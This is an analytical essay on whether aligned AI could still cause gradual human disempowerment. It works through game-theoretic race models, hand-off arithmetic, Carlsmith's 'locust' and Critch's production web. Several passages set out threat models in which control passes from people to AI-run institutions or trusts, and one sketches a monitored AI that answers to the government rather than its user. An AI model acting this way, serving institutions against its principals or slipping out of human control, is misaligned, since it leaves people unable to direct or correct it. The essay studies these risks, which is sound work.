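The most obvious disadvantage is the delay from waiting for human approval. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes competitors outpacing anyone who refuses to rely on AI for decisions, while each attempt to maintain oversight only confirms that business moves faster than people can follow. The paper doesn't estimate the size of the disadvantage, but it could become enormous, since Aguirre (2025) expects in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people.

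Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, is that the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a product, including one day of directors' meetings. AI that works 100 times faster cuts the other 99 days to about one. The company then takes about two days, while a rival that has abolished the meetings takes about one. If AI works 1,000 times faster, the company takes about eleven times as long as its rival. The company's relative disadvantage therefore grows as the AI improves, even though the meetings still take one day.

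An aligned AI that acted without daily approval would remove nearly all of this disadvantage. The directors could meet once a year to discuss what they wanted the money for, and the AI would keep working in the meantime. Greenblatt could therefore agree that waiting for humans was uncompetitive without giving up his conclusion.

The owners would lose control, because they would in time go from delegating decisions to handing them over. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that effective control would end up with the AI systems, and this may well be right about day-to-day decisions. But their account doesn't explain why an aligned AI would stop sending the profits to the company's owners, so it is much better evidence that people would lose control than that they would lose power.

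### Knowing that the AI is safe

Before an owner can stop approving decisions, she needs some reason to trust her AI. The defender expected high-quality assurance that an AI is aligned to remain extremely costly even if alignment were solved. The defender argued that it would be irresponsible to rely on even a perfectly aligned AI without such assurance, but that people willing to say "seems aligned, let's ship" would win.

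Letting an AI act without daily approval doesn't remove the cost of testing it, and makes the tests more important because fewer people are around to notice a fault. An AI can help with the tests, but its reports are weak evidence until someone has established that it is honest.

Whether the disadvantage lasts depends on how often the owner has to repeat the tests and how long they take. Suppose each new generation of AI takes 26 weeks of work, and a careful company tests each one for two weeks before building on it. The company needs 28 weeks per generation while a careless rival needs 26, so it is about 7% slower, and its size relative to the rival halves after roughly 14 of the rival's doublings. If an AI that people already trust can test its successor in an afternoon, the disadvantage almost disappears.

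Even a lasting disadvantage of this kind supports the defender's argument less than it seems to. If alignment really is solved, the careless company's AI is aligned too, and its owners just lack proof. If they win the competition, the burden of proving alignment has shifted power from careful people to careless ones, which is a bad way to decide who holds power but still leaves humans in control. For all humans to lose power, the careless owners would have to be wrong about their AI, in which case alignment wasn't solved for them.

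### Aligning each successor

Greenblatt admitted that aligned AI systems might fail to align their successors, but he still counted this as a one-time loss. The defender pointed out that an obedient AI could honestly tell its users that it could build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned successor would win them the competition. The defender expected people to accept that gamble.

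People who want to maximize their expected power should accept an AI successor with a 90% chance of being aligned if they would lose more than a tenth of that power by refusing. But they may face the same choice with the next generation. The chance that every successor was aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%, after ten such gambles, and about 12% after twenty. The people who seized every advantage would then most likely control nothing, even though none of their decisions was an obvious mistake.

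The result changes if the risk falls as the AI gets better at alignment. Suppose it halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The chance that all the successors are aligned then levels off at about 81%. That is a one-off loss of the kind Greenblatt describes, so he doesn't need each handover to be perfectly safe, as long as the risk shrinks fast enough.

Constant risk wouldn't necessarily disempower everyone either. If a hundred companies of equal size each took ten of these gambles independently, about 35 would still be under human control. Some humans would keep power, as Greenblatt expects, but humans would lose control of most of the resources. But if all the companies used the same alignment method, they might all fail together.

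Hendrycks and colleagues discuss what would happen if AI systems took over AI research entirely, with each generation designing the next. They compare controlling this process to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission, and say that it requires "an evolving process, not a one-off solution." They also say that nobody can safely run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages, so developers could rely less on trial and error. This supports the view that keeping humans in charge would be a lasting disadvantage, but they assume existing safeguards, which they consider unreliable. If alignment were solved, the process would begin from a much better position.

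Participants in a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues had a similar disagreement. One took the paper's underlying view to be that alignment will improve gradually and never reach a point where people can delegate all the work. Humans would have to stay involved for many decades at least, and an AI that seemed perfectly aligned might show its faults only over long periods. Another participant agreed that progress would probably be gradual but thought it could still be fast, perhaps taking only a few months or years to produce AI that stayed aligned with one person's preferences almost indefinitely.

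David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, has since accepted the critics' point that AI agents aligned with one person or organisation would at some point naturally start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment themselves. An aligned AI acting without daily approval could therefore do much of the alignment work at its own speed, so B wouldn't have to wait for human researchers. B would still have to put some resources into checking the aims of successor AIs. A rival that didn't care about those aims could skip some of the checks, though not all, because it would still need its AI systems to work together. Acting without approval therefore reduces the tax from this source, but the tax is temporary only if the risk falls rapidly.

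### Keeping people alive and comfortable

Machines that have no humans to support can reinvest everything. A participant in the discussion said that the land and energy a person needs could run a lot of AI doing more valuable work. Greenblatt replied that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of world output today, and that the share would fall as AI made the economy larger. World output is about $100 trillion, so 1% is roughly $125 a person per year, which can't cover much more than a very basic diet. His opponent said that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take closer to 100% of today's output.

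Both figures become manageable if the economy grows enough. If output rises a hundredfold, maintaining today's entire standard of living costs 1% of it. The burden of maintaining a fixed standard of living therefore shrinks as the economy grows, but it may be heavy during the transition, when AI is already competing for land and energy and the economy hasn't yet grown much.

The same participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a human $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers, while the other spends it all on ten. Investors would prefer the second company, which could cut its prices, take the first company's customers and eventually bankrupt it. Greenblatt answered that this wasn't relevant to his claim. He accepted that everyone might soon be out of work, and was arguing only that keeping people alive would be cheap and that some of them could stay in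 control.

He is right that the example is about human employees rather than human owners. Suppose a human owner does no work and draws $5,000 a month. That is half the budget of the small company in the example, but only 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $10 million a month. The owner becomes a lasting burden only if her draw grows with the company.

The participant then asked whether a nation that paid its citizens a basic income would lose to one that spent everything on power. As before, a fixed payment would matter less each year, but promising citizens a constant share of national income would slow the nation's growth for as long as the promise lasted.

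An aligned AI can't remove this last kind of cost by acting without approval, because its principal wants to spend the money. It could tell her how much future influence she will lose by spending it, and she could decide to save more. But an AI that refused to let her spend anything would no longer be serving her.

### Can goodness compete?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examined the general form of this problem in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He thinks that human workers clearly can't compete with advanced AI in the long run, but that human values might. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' care for their children directs it. Similarly, AI could do all the fighting and earning in service of human values.

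Carlsmith argues that this could fail because of two different alignment taxes. One is the burden of getting an AI to pursue the right values at all, which technical alignment research tries to reduce. The other comes from the values themselves and remains even when the AI pursues them perfectly. He considers this the clearest way to express what still frightens people about gradual disempowerment once they assume alignment is solved.

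His main example is a rival he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips, by contrast, has to save some resources to make them. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would refuse to do this, and so might arrive second everywhere. They could try to reach an agreement with the paperclip maker, which also dislikes waste, but they have nothing to offer the locust, which doesn't see burning the galaxy as waste.

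More ordinary values can also put a competitor at a disadvantage. Like Christiano, Carlsmith worries about scruples, such as a refusal to inflict suffering. People may also want to reflect before committing themselves, while a less cautious rival goes ahead and makes mistakes even by its own standards. An AI acting without daily approval could reduce the disadvantage of reflection by gathering resources while its principal thought things over. But if she refused to inflict suffering, that disadvantage would remain, because an aligned AI would refuse too.

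In the questions after the talk, one listener objected that such handicaps could fall on bad values as easily as on good ones. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could pick whichever rival had the advantage. The strategy-stealing assumption would be a very strong claim if it had to hold against every possible set of values. He found hope in the possibility that real competition would never produce a locust. Another listener pointed out that there are no locusts today and that the first ones would be only partly locusts. Carlsmith replied that there would still be a pull in that direction. That pull matters more to the dispute about gradual disempowerment than a pure locust does, because it could arise without anyone designing a locust, if companies that pay out a little less grow a little faster than the others.

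A listener also suggested that markets reward goodness, because companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to whoever has money. If AI systems have most of the money and want staples and paperclips, a perfectly functioning market will produce those.

A commenter under the transcript thought that he had exaggerated the loss. The commenter put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation. This estimate is a guess, and it treats the loss as total if attack wins and negligible if defence does. But the growth formula leaves out the possibility that owners can defend what they have and nothing is left to claim. Faster growth would then no longer help anyone, and the shares people held at that point would become permanent. The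 lasting disadvantage would become a one-off loss, whose size would depend on how long the race had gone on. The commenter also worried that a rush to launch space probes could disadvantage people who wanted to reflect first, which would make the early years especially important.

Carlsmith doesn't think coordination alone solves the problem, because a locust won't agree to stop. Others would have to prevent anyone from creating such a rival, or limit how far it could grow. He finds this frightening, since a body strong enough to do it could also become a tyranny or end all experimentation, but he thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such control. This would remove much of the appeal of Greenblatt's argument, because people who want more than growth might need someone with the power to restrain those who want only growth.

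## When does a race waste human power, and when does it transfer it?

Carlsmith's locust is a threat because it wants something nobody else wants. But competitors who want much the same things can also harm one another by trying to get ahead. In a negative-sum race, their efforts shrink the total they compete for. Greenblatt thought AI could bring such races. Even leaving aside misaligned AI, he found it plausible that conflict during very rapid technological progress would kill more than half of all people, which he called obviously very bad. He still didn't expect every human to lose power, because the survivors would own whatever was left.

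Whether he is right depends on where the losses go. Two countries that each spend a tenth of their income on missiles they never fire have wasted that money, but they keep the other nine tenths. If one of them is willing to risk a nuclear war and the other isn't, the reckless one may get its way in every dispute, and power moves from cautious people to reckless ones. In both cases, any power gained goes to people. Total disempowerment requires either a transfer of resources to where no human decides how to use them, or destruction so complete that nobody survives.

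### A cautious player against a reckless one

Dai built a small game to show why people can't always copy a rival's strategy. Players A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win, and they value the possible outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A wants to win but would find B's victory acceptable. B cares only about winning, and would find A's victory as bad as the ruin of both.

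A moves first. She can press a button that ends the game, with a 60% chance that she wins and a 40% chance that both lose. She can surrender, in which case B wins. Or she can pass the button to B, who then has the same options, with a 60% chance of winning if he presses. If he also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means starting with the last choice. If the button reaches B, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. So he will press. A can work this out in advance, and her options are therefore worth:

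- surrender: 2
- press: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- pass, after which B presses: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

She surrenders. Nobody presses the button, and B wins everything without running any risk.

A has the same button as B, but she can't copy his strategy. If she threatened to press it unless he gave up, he wouldn't believe her, because he would know that she preferred his victory to the gamble. B's threat works because he would carry it out. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes a fixed total, and the payoffs in this game add up to 3, 5 or 0 depending on who wins.

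Recklessness helps a player in this game only against someone cautious. If B valued A's victory at 2, as she values his, passing would be worth 2.5 to him, so both would pass and a coin toss would decide the winner. If A cared as little about B's victory as he does about hers, she would press at once, since otherwise he would, and there would be a 40% chance that both lost. A also gives in only if B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to her, which is 60% of the value of her own. If it were worth less, she would press.

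AI development may include contests of this kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the people most willing to drop safety may be the first to build superintelligence. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were probably never serious contenders, but one reckless contender is enough in Dai's game.

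When A surrenders, her power goes to another person, B, who wanted it more and feared ruin less. If this happened repeatedly, power would concentrate among the most reckless people, which is alarming but leaves humans in control.

### Burning one galaxy to win another

Dai used a different game to show how a race can waste resources. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what they own to send out colonists, and receives a share of the new galaxy equal to their share of everything burned. If A burns an amount a and B burns b, A ends up with:

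(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

Each unit A burns is lost to her, but burning more increases her winnings at a rate of b/(a + b)² per unit. She should keep burning until that rate falls to 1. Since the players are in identical positions, they burn the same amount, so a/(2a)² = 1, which gives a = 0.25. Each player burns half of what they own and wins half of the new galaxy, ending up with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy equally, each would have had 1.

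Economists have a standard formula for contests of this type. With n competitors, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, so together they spend (n − 1)/n of it:

| Competitors | Each burns | All together burn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

In a ten-player version of Dai's contest, each player starts with a tenth of the first galaxy, burns nine tenths of that share, and wins a tenth of the second galaxy. Each ends up with 0.11 galaxies instead of the 0.20 they could have had by agreement. Together they waste 0.9 galaxies, but they still own all of the remaining 1.1. However many players join, they never burn more than the prize is worth, because nobody gains by burning more than they expect to win.

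The waste also depends on how much the players are able to burn. If the same two players were competing for a hundred galaxies, they would burn their entire home galaxy and still lose only about 1% of the total. In this model, players waste a large share of the total only when the prize is roughly as big as the resources they can use to compete for it. The danger of such waste is greater when they can burn each new galaxy to reach the next.

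Dai took this worry from economics. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star when nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed territory, so whoever lands first keeps it. Colonists slightly ahead of the rest reach the empty places first, and so do their descendants, until the frontier belongs to those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. At the very front, on average only one of the ships that leave each colony survives to found another, so interstellar travel consumes all the growth.

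But Hanson's model also predicts large regions full of unused resources behind the frontier, since colonists in a hurry don't stay to use them. A participant in the discussion with Dai pointed out that Hanson never estimates what fraction of the total a race would destroy, and that it could be less than a millionth. The participant once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy, but after looking into it put the chance at about 30%.

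Greenblatt also expected little waste. He thought, though he admitted he hadn't examined the question seriously, that a tiny fraction of resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so using more wouldn't help. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supports part of this. Its authors had earlier outlined how a civilisation could use a small fraction of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy. However, they hadn't optimised that plan for speed, which is what matters in a race.

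The physics gives some support to both of them. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram as accelerating it to 99%, and saves around 9,000 years on a journey of a million light years. A competitor who must arrive first might spend that energy, and still more for the next small increase in speed. But another participant replied that the gains soon become too small to matter, and Dai agreed that this seemed right. He suggested that competitors would then send more ships, including warships, rather than faster ones. Nobody in the exchange had a good estimate of how much this would waste.

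The estimate matters less to the dispute about gradual disempowerment than it seems to, because a burned galaxy is of no use to anyone and so can't give power to something that isn't human. If the colonists are people, or aligned AI systems acting for people, humans control whatever isn't burned. Hanson's frontier favours colonists who value being there, but that affects only which people hold the new territory.

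### Is the long run a fixed total?

Greenblatt's general reply to Dai was that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the situation is mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the distant future. Such people want long-run resources, and the competition hardly changes the total. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that could spread through the universe and destroy everything it reached.

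Dai thought there were more exceptions than that. Large wars could destroy or degrade much of what people were competing for. Even if no war started, the possibility would affect bargaining, because some competitors could credibly threaten mutual destruction while more altruistic ones could not. He also mentioned that resources might be worth more when one owner holds them all. A black hole with twice the mass might be more than twice as useful. If its usefulness grew with the square of its mass, for instance, two owners with half the mass each would together have only half the value a single owner would, so even a peaceful division would waste something.

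Greenblatt answered that competitors would find it particularly easy to negotiate their way out of a race across space, because he didn't expect many of them to have locust-like values. Dai replied that easy negotiation doesn't make strategy-stealing work. His button game already ends without anyone taking a risk, and no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other, but the cautious player still loses the prize.

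Dai is right, and this limits what the critics can claim from Taylor's theorem. In the critics' defense, one participant said that people who talk about strategy-stealing don't usually assume it holds. They use it to find specific reasons it might fail, then ask how much each one matters. By this participant's count, only two of Christiano's eleven failures occur because the total isn't fixed.

But Dai's objections explain how most people could lose power much better than they explain how everyone could. The winners of a war take whatever they haven't destroyed, and someone who makes a successful threat gains what the victim gives up. The exceptions are a war or a vacuum decay that kills everyone, but those would be sudden catastrophes rather than a gradual loss of influence. Greenblatt concedes that everyone could in principle seek power and end up with almost none, but this still needs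 an example in which something other than a person gains power.

### How self-interest could give power away

The following example is invented and doesn't come from anyone in the debate. Its numbers are only meant to make the mechanism easy to follow.

N companies each control 1 unit of resources. Any of them can irreversibly hand off some of its decisions to AI. A hand-off lets a company act faster than its rivals and win an amount g from them. It also moves an amount L out of human control, and this loss falls equally on all N companies. Perhaps each hand-off makes the courts that protect everyone's property depend a little less on people.

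The company that makes the hand-off gains g but bears only its own share of the loss, so handing off pays if:

g > L/N

With ten companies, g = 0.05 and L = 0.2, a company that hands off gains 0.05 and loses 0.02, so it comes out 0.03 ahead whatever the others do. All ten therefore hand off. The gains cancel out, since each company wins 0.05 from its rivals and loses 0.05 to them. But each company also bears a 0.02 share of the loss from each of the ten hand-offs, so it ends up with 0.8.

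A company that refused while the other nine went ahead would have only 0.77. Honest advice wouldn't help the owners, just as it didn't help the captains of the fifty fishing boats.

If each of ten such rounds takes the same proportion of what the companies have left, they keep 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what they started with. After twenty rounds they keep about 1%. No company has gained on any other, though all of them have acted in their own interest throughout.

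The result resembles the ten-player contest for a galaxy, in which the competitors use up 90% of the prize, except that here the other 89% still exists. No human directs it, and it can be used to bid against people for land and energy.

With two companies, neither hands off, even without a treaty, because each would bear 0.1, half the loss from its own hand-off, to gain only 0.05. With these numbers, handing off becomes worthwhile when there are more than four companies. This fits Davidson's intuition that a handful of powerful people could look after their own interests.

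The number of companies matters only because it determines how much of the loss the decision-maker bears. With these values of g and L, any owner who bore more than a quarter of the loss would refuse. Greenblatt's shareholders would therefore refuse, because they would bear nearly all of the loss if they voted away control of their own profits. An owner whose hand-off slightly weakens something that every owner relies on would bear too little of the loss to refuse.

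If the prize is large enough, people will take risks even when the potential loss falls only on them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe round moves a company forward by 1, and an unsafe round by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe rounds add to the risk that a company loses everything it has earned, including the prize, but they don't endanger its rival.

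*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the expected payoffs in a game of this kind for companies that always play safe or never do. Two safe companies expect 59 each. An unsafe company facing a safe one expects 121.6 if it escapes disaster, and its safe rival expects 5.4. Two companies can both stay safe in equilibrium only if unsafe play carries at least a 51.5% chance of losing everything, because at a lower risk each would do better by switching to unsafe play. Between 51.5% and 92%, both may play safe or both may play unsafe, depending on what each expects of the other.

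A company that loses everything in this game harms itself and perhaps helps its competitor. The loss in the hand-off example is more dangerous for humans as a group because the company that causes it bears little of it.

### What if they can watch each other?

The ten companies might behave differently if they expected to face the same choice every year. Suppose the amounts stay the same in each round, and everyone can see who has handed off. The companies hold back, understanding that if any one hands off, all will hand off in every later round.

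A company that breaks this understanding gains 0.03 once and then loses 0.2 in each round after that. Let d be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that the round after next has a weight of d², and so on. The future losses then add up to 0.2 × d/(1 − d). This is at least as large as the immediate gain when:

d ≥ 0.03/0.23 ≈ 0.13

That doesn't require much patience. An owner who discounts the future by 10% a year would meet the condition even if the rounds were twenty years apart. If the others answered a hand-off only once and then resumed holding back, the required weight would still be only 0.15.

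Secrecy is a bigger problem. If a company could hide its hand-offs for ten rounds before the others noticed, it would gain ten times before losing anything, and restraint would hold only if d were at least 0.82. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing itself will make developers more secretive. Restraint also fails if a single hand-off could decide the whole competition, because the winner would face no next round.

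This restraint is also fragile. Under the formula, even a thousand companies could hold back with d at about 0.2. But a few of those companies would be careless or desperate, and one hand-off or false alarm would lead all the others to stop holding back. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the companies would start holding back, because if each expects the others to hand off, handing off remains its best choice.

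*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar choice between racing and restraint in more detail. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop their technology, from a pause to maximum speed, while safety research advances at its own rate. In the "pacing profile", a firm that is behind always races. The leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level and not too far beyond the safe point, both pause.

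At intermediate levels of danger, pacing and all-out racing are both equilibria. Patience, faster safety progress and greater danger all make pacing more likely to be an equilibrium. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms could, so faster safety research wouldn't guarantee restraint.

Some researchers think people are too quick to see these situations as traps. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. The ten companies are in this position in any single round. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing increases dangers to the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race. This argument is most convincing for two or three rivals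 who each bear much of the harm from any disaster and watch each other closely. It is less convincing for a small company in a crowded market.

None of this fully supports Greenblatt's claim that people can keep their power without coordinating. Each company must still watch the others and trust that they will respond to a hand-off. That is a weak form of coordination, which requires no signed agreement and is much easier than a treaty.

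### When the common loss is an unsafe AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race with the same basic problem, in which each competitor gains by taking a risk that everyone shares. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weaker capability by cutting precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

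A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. By this measure, the cautious player in Dai's button game has an enmity of one third and the reckless one an enmity of 1.

The teams' capabilities are random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same level of safety.

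If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ set to 1, it works out as follows:

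| Teams | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

These percentages show how strongly the danger depends on the number of rivals and on how much they dislike one another, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of µ or e. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them, for instance by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims.

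They also found that knowledge of the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 4, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities. The chance of disaster is about 8% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 23% if each also knows the other's. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

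*Information Hazards in AI Races* adds that information can also help, because teams that discover a large capability gap between them may compete less. Neither effect contradicts the value of openness in the hand-off example, where companies watch what their rivals have done so that they can respond. Armstrong and colleagues instead ask what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are.

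The model supports the view that everyone could lose power, because its teams are rational, know the danger and still bring about a disaster that none of them wants. But the disaster comes from an AI that its builders failed to make safe. If they could make it safe without losing any speed, every team would choose s = 1 and the shared danger would disappear. Once AI is aligned, the model supports this view only to the extent that some other shared loss replaces the disaster caused by unsafe AI.

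### How small could the loss be?

The hand-off example has the same gap, because it assumes that L is greater than zero. If L is zero, the ten companies all hand off, win 0.05 from one another, and end up with what they had before. On Greenblatt's view, L is zero or close to it for aligned AI, because whatever such an AI earns still belongs to its principal. The arithmetic shows only that self-interest won't stop hand-offs if they move some power out of human hands and the loss is spread widely enough. It can't show that Greenblatt is wrong about L.

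A small L isn't necessarily safe, however. If L is only 0.01, even two companies will hand off in a single round, because each loses 0.005 to gain 0.05. Fear of retaliation also restrains them less, because retaliation would take so little from them. Two companies will hold back only if they give the next round a weight of at least about 0.82, whereas when L was 0.2 they held back at any weight. After ten rounds they would still have 90% of what they started with, a loss they might barely notice, but after a hundred rounds they would have 37%.

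The example makes other assumptions that favour the pessimists. It treats every loss as permanent, though people might recover some of their losses once they saw where it was going. It also keeps L constant. If the loss halved each round, starting at 0.2, the companies would keep about 65% however long they went on. Finally, it assumes that companies gain only from their rivals, whereas real hand-offs might also make the whole economy more productive. If output grew by half in each round while the human share fell by a fifth, people would get 20% richer every round and have little reason to complain until their influence was nearly gone.

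## If every AI obeys, how could control pass to something that is not a person?

In the invented example of the ten companies, each hand-off moved a little power out of human hands, but the example doesn't show where that power went. Where it goes is the hardest question for anyone who thinks that all humans could lose power. If no human gains it, something other than a person must, even though every AI involved does what its principal wants.

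### The King's tax collectors

In the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit argues that control could pass to institutions themselves, because the AI systems of a company or a state will serve its institutional interests rather than the people nominally at its head. He thinks Davidson is wrong to picture a few dozen people controlling states and large companies. In his view, the person in charge is often closer to a servant, who gets status and money for doing what the organisation needs.

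His example is the British Crown. HM Revenue and Customs, the UK's tax authority, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies charged and could spend the money. The authority still bears the King's name, but he has little say in what it collects and can't spend it. Davidson expects people with formal power over the state to keep their power, but Kulveit asks why formal power should continue to give them real power.

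Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. Parliament's supporters overthrew James II and replaced him with a king who accepted far narrower powers. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. When Parliament asked later kings to give up their remaining powers, those kings knew they might be overthrown or killed if they refused. The commenter thought the real parallel would be AI systems violently taking over some countries while others surrendered, which is a conventional AI takeover.

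According to another comment, medieval kings never had all the power they claimed, because they depended on nobles who could remove them. The nobles put up with a king partly because his court settled their disputes. When kings later gained something close to the power they claimed, that reason for having a king disappeared. If this is right, people can stay at the head of an institution for centuries because others find the position useful, and lose it when others no longer do.

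The history supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power attached to it. It is much weaker evidence that power can pass to something that is not a person, because the king's power went to Parliament, to ministers and eventually to voters. For the example to model total disempowerment, the tax authority would have to collect and spend money in ways that no minister or voter could change.

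### Why wouldn't officeholders change the AI's goals?

Davidson asked Kulveit why, if a government's AI systems were going to push officeholders aside, the officeholders wouldn't see it coming and adjust the systems' goals. Davidson also asked why the systems, if they really served the state, wouldn't pursue its formal goals, such as protecting its people.

Kulveit had already described the difficulty with changing the goals. If government AI serves the state in general, he expects the humans in office to end up approving whatever it proposes, with no real power of their own. If it instead serves particular people, such as the president, that would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight the change.

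This suggests one reason people who want power might still put an AI under nobody's personal command. Suppose ten officials each want to control the government's AI. If they fight over it, one wins everything and the other nine get nothing, so each can expect a tenth of the prize on average. If they bind it to a constitution, each gets something worth, say, three tenths of the prize. All ten should prefer the constitution out of rational self-interest.

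The ten officials would presumably keep the right to amend their instructions to the AI. But suppose an amendment needs seven votes, and every policy the AI adopts suits at least four officials. Those four can block any correction. They do so because they prefer the policy to what the others would replace it with, even though they didn't choose it, and a different four may block the next correction. The officials can prevent any policy that seven of them dislike enough to reverse, but they have little control over which of the remaining policies the AI adopts.

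Officials could plausibly lose much of their control this way. It is less plausible that they would lose all their power, since they could still overrule the AI on anything that threatened most of them. Davidson's second question is also somewhat relevant here, because an AI that faithfully followed a decent constitution would keep feeding and defending people.

Ryan Greenblatt made a similar argument about companies in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He doubted that people running an organisation would put an AI in charge of its "mission" and leave themselves out, because nearly all of them would see how much they stood to lose. A company's explicit purpose is to benefit its shareholders, and shareholders wouldn't benefit from losing their power. If a few organisations did escape their owners' control, everyone else could go to court, and those organisations would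 probably take only some of the world's resources.

He made one exception, agreeing that people would be in trouble if they literally aligned every AI to something like the mission of a non-profit. For example, a founder might leave ten billion dollars to a trust with instructions to enlarge a seed collection forever. Human trustees would reinterpret the instructions after a few decades, or retire and leave the matter to others, but AI trustees might follow them exactly for a thousand years. No person would then decide how to use the money, even though the AI obeyed perfectly. This is the clearest case of control passing to something that isn't a person, and how much control passes this way depends on how much property people leave in such trusts.

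Kulveit also questioned whether good advice would be enough to prevent such mistakes. He jokingly imagined a leader whose AI tells him that his country is heading for gradual disempowerment and needs a massive reform of government. The AI then says it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned systems are monitoring it, and offers him mental health advice instead. This is a real gap in the critics' argument, because an AI can be honest with the person asking and still answer to somebody else.

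### How far do companies drift from their owners?

Companies provide some evidence, because most shareholders gave up making decisions long ago. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classed 44% as controlled by management because ownership was too dispersed for any shareholder or small group to direct the company.

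Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied what managers do with such freedom in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). Several US states had passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which weakened one of the main threats to managers who neglected their shareholders. Protected managers paid workers more, closed fewer old plants and built fewer new ones. Productivity and profits fell.

So companies drift when nobody can punish the people running them. But the drift in this case was moderate and benefited the managers and workers. The case doesn't show an organisation pursuing something no human in it wanted.

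Automation could reduce this drift or make it worse. An AI manager aligned with the shareholders would not want a quiet life, so drift from that cause should shrink. But if the AI serves "the company" instead, no staff would be left to refuse its instructions or warn the shareholders.

### Companies that mostly trade with each other

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a larger version of the problem in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, software that helps managers gradually replaces them, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until they form what he calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they have harmed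 anyone. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people are sure, they depend on the web too heavily to stop it, and it eventually uses up things that only humans need, such as drinking water and farmland.

Critch argued that the outcome doesn't depend on any particular company, because one that refuses to automate loses its customers to another that does.

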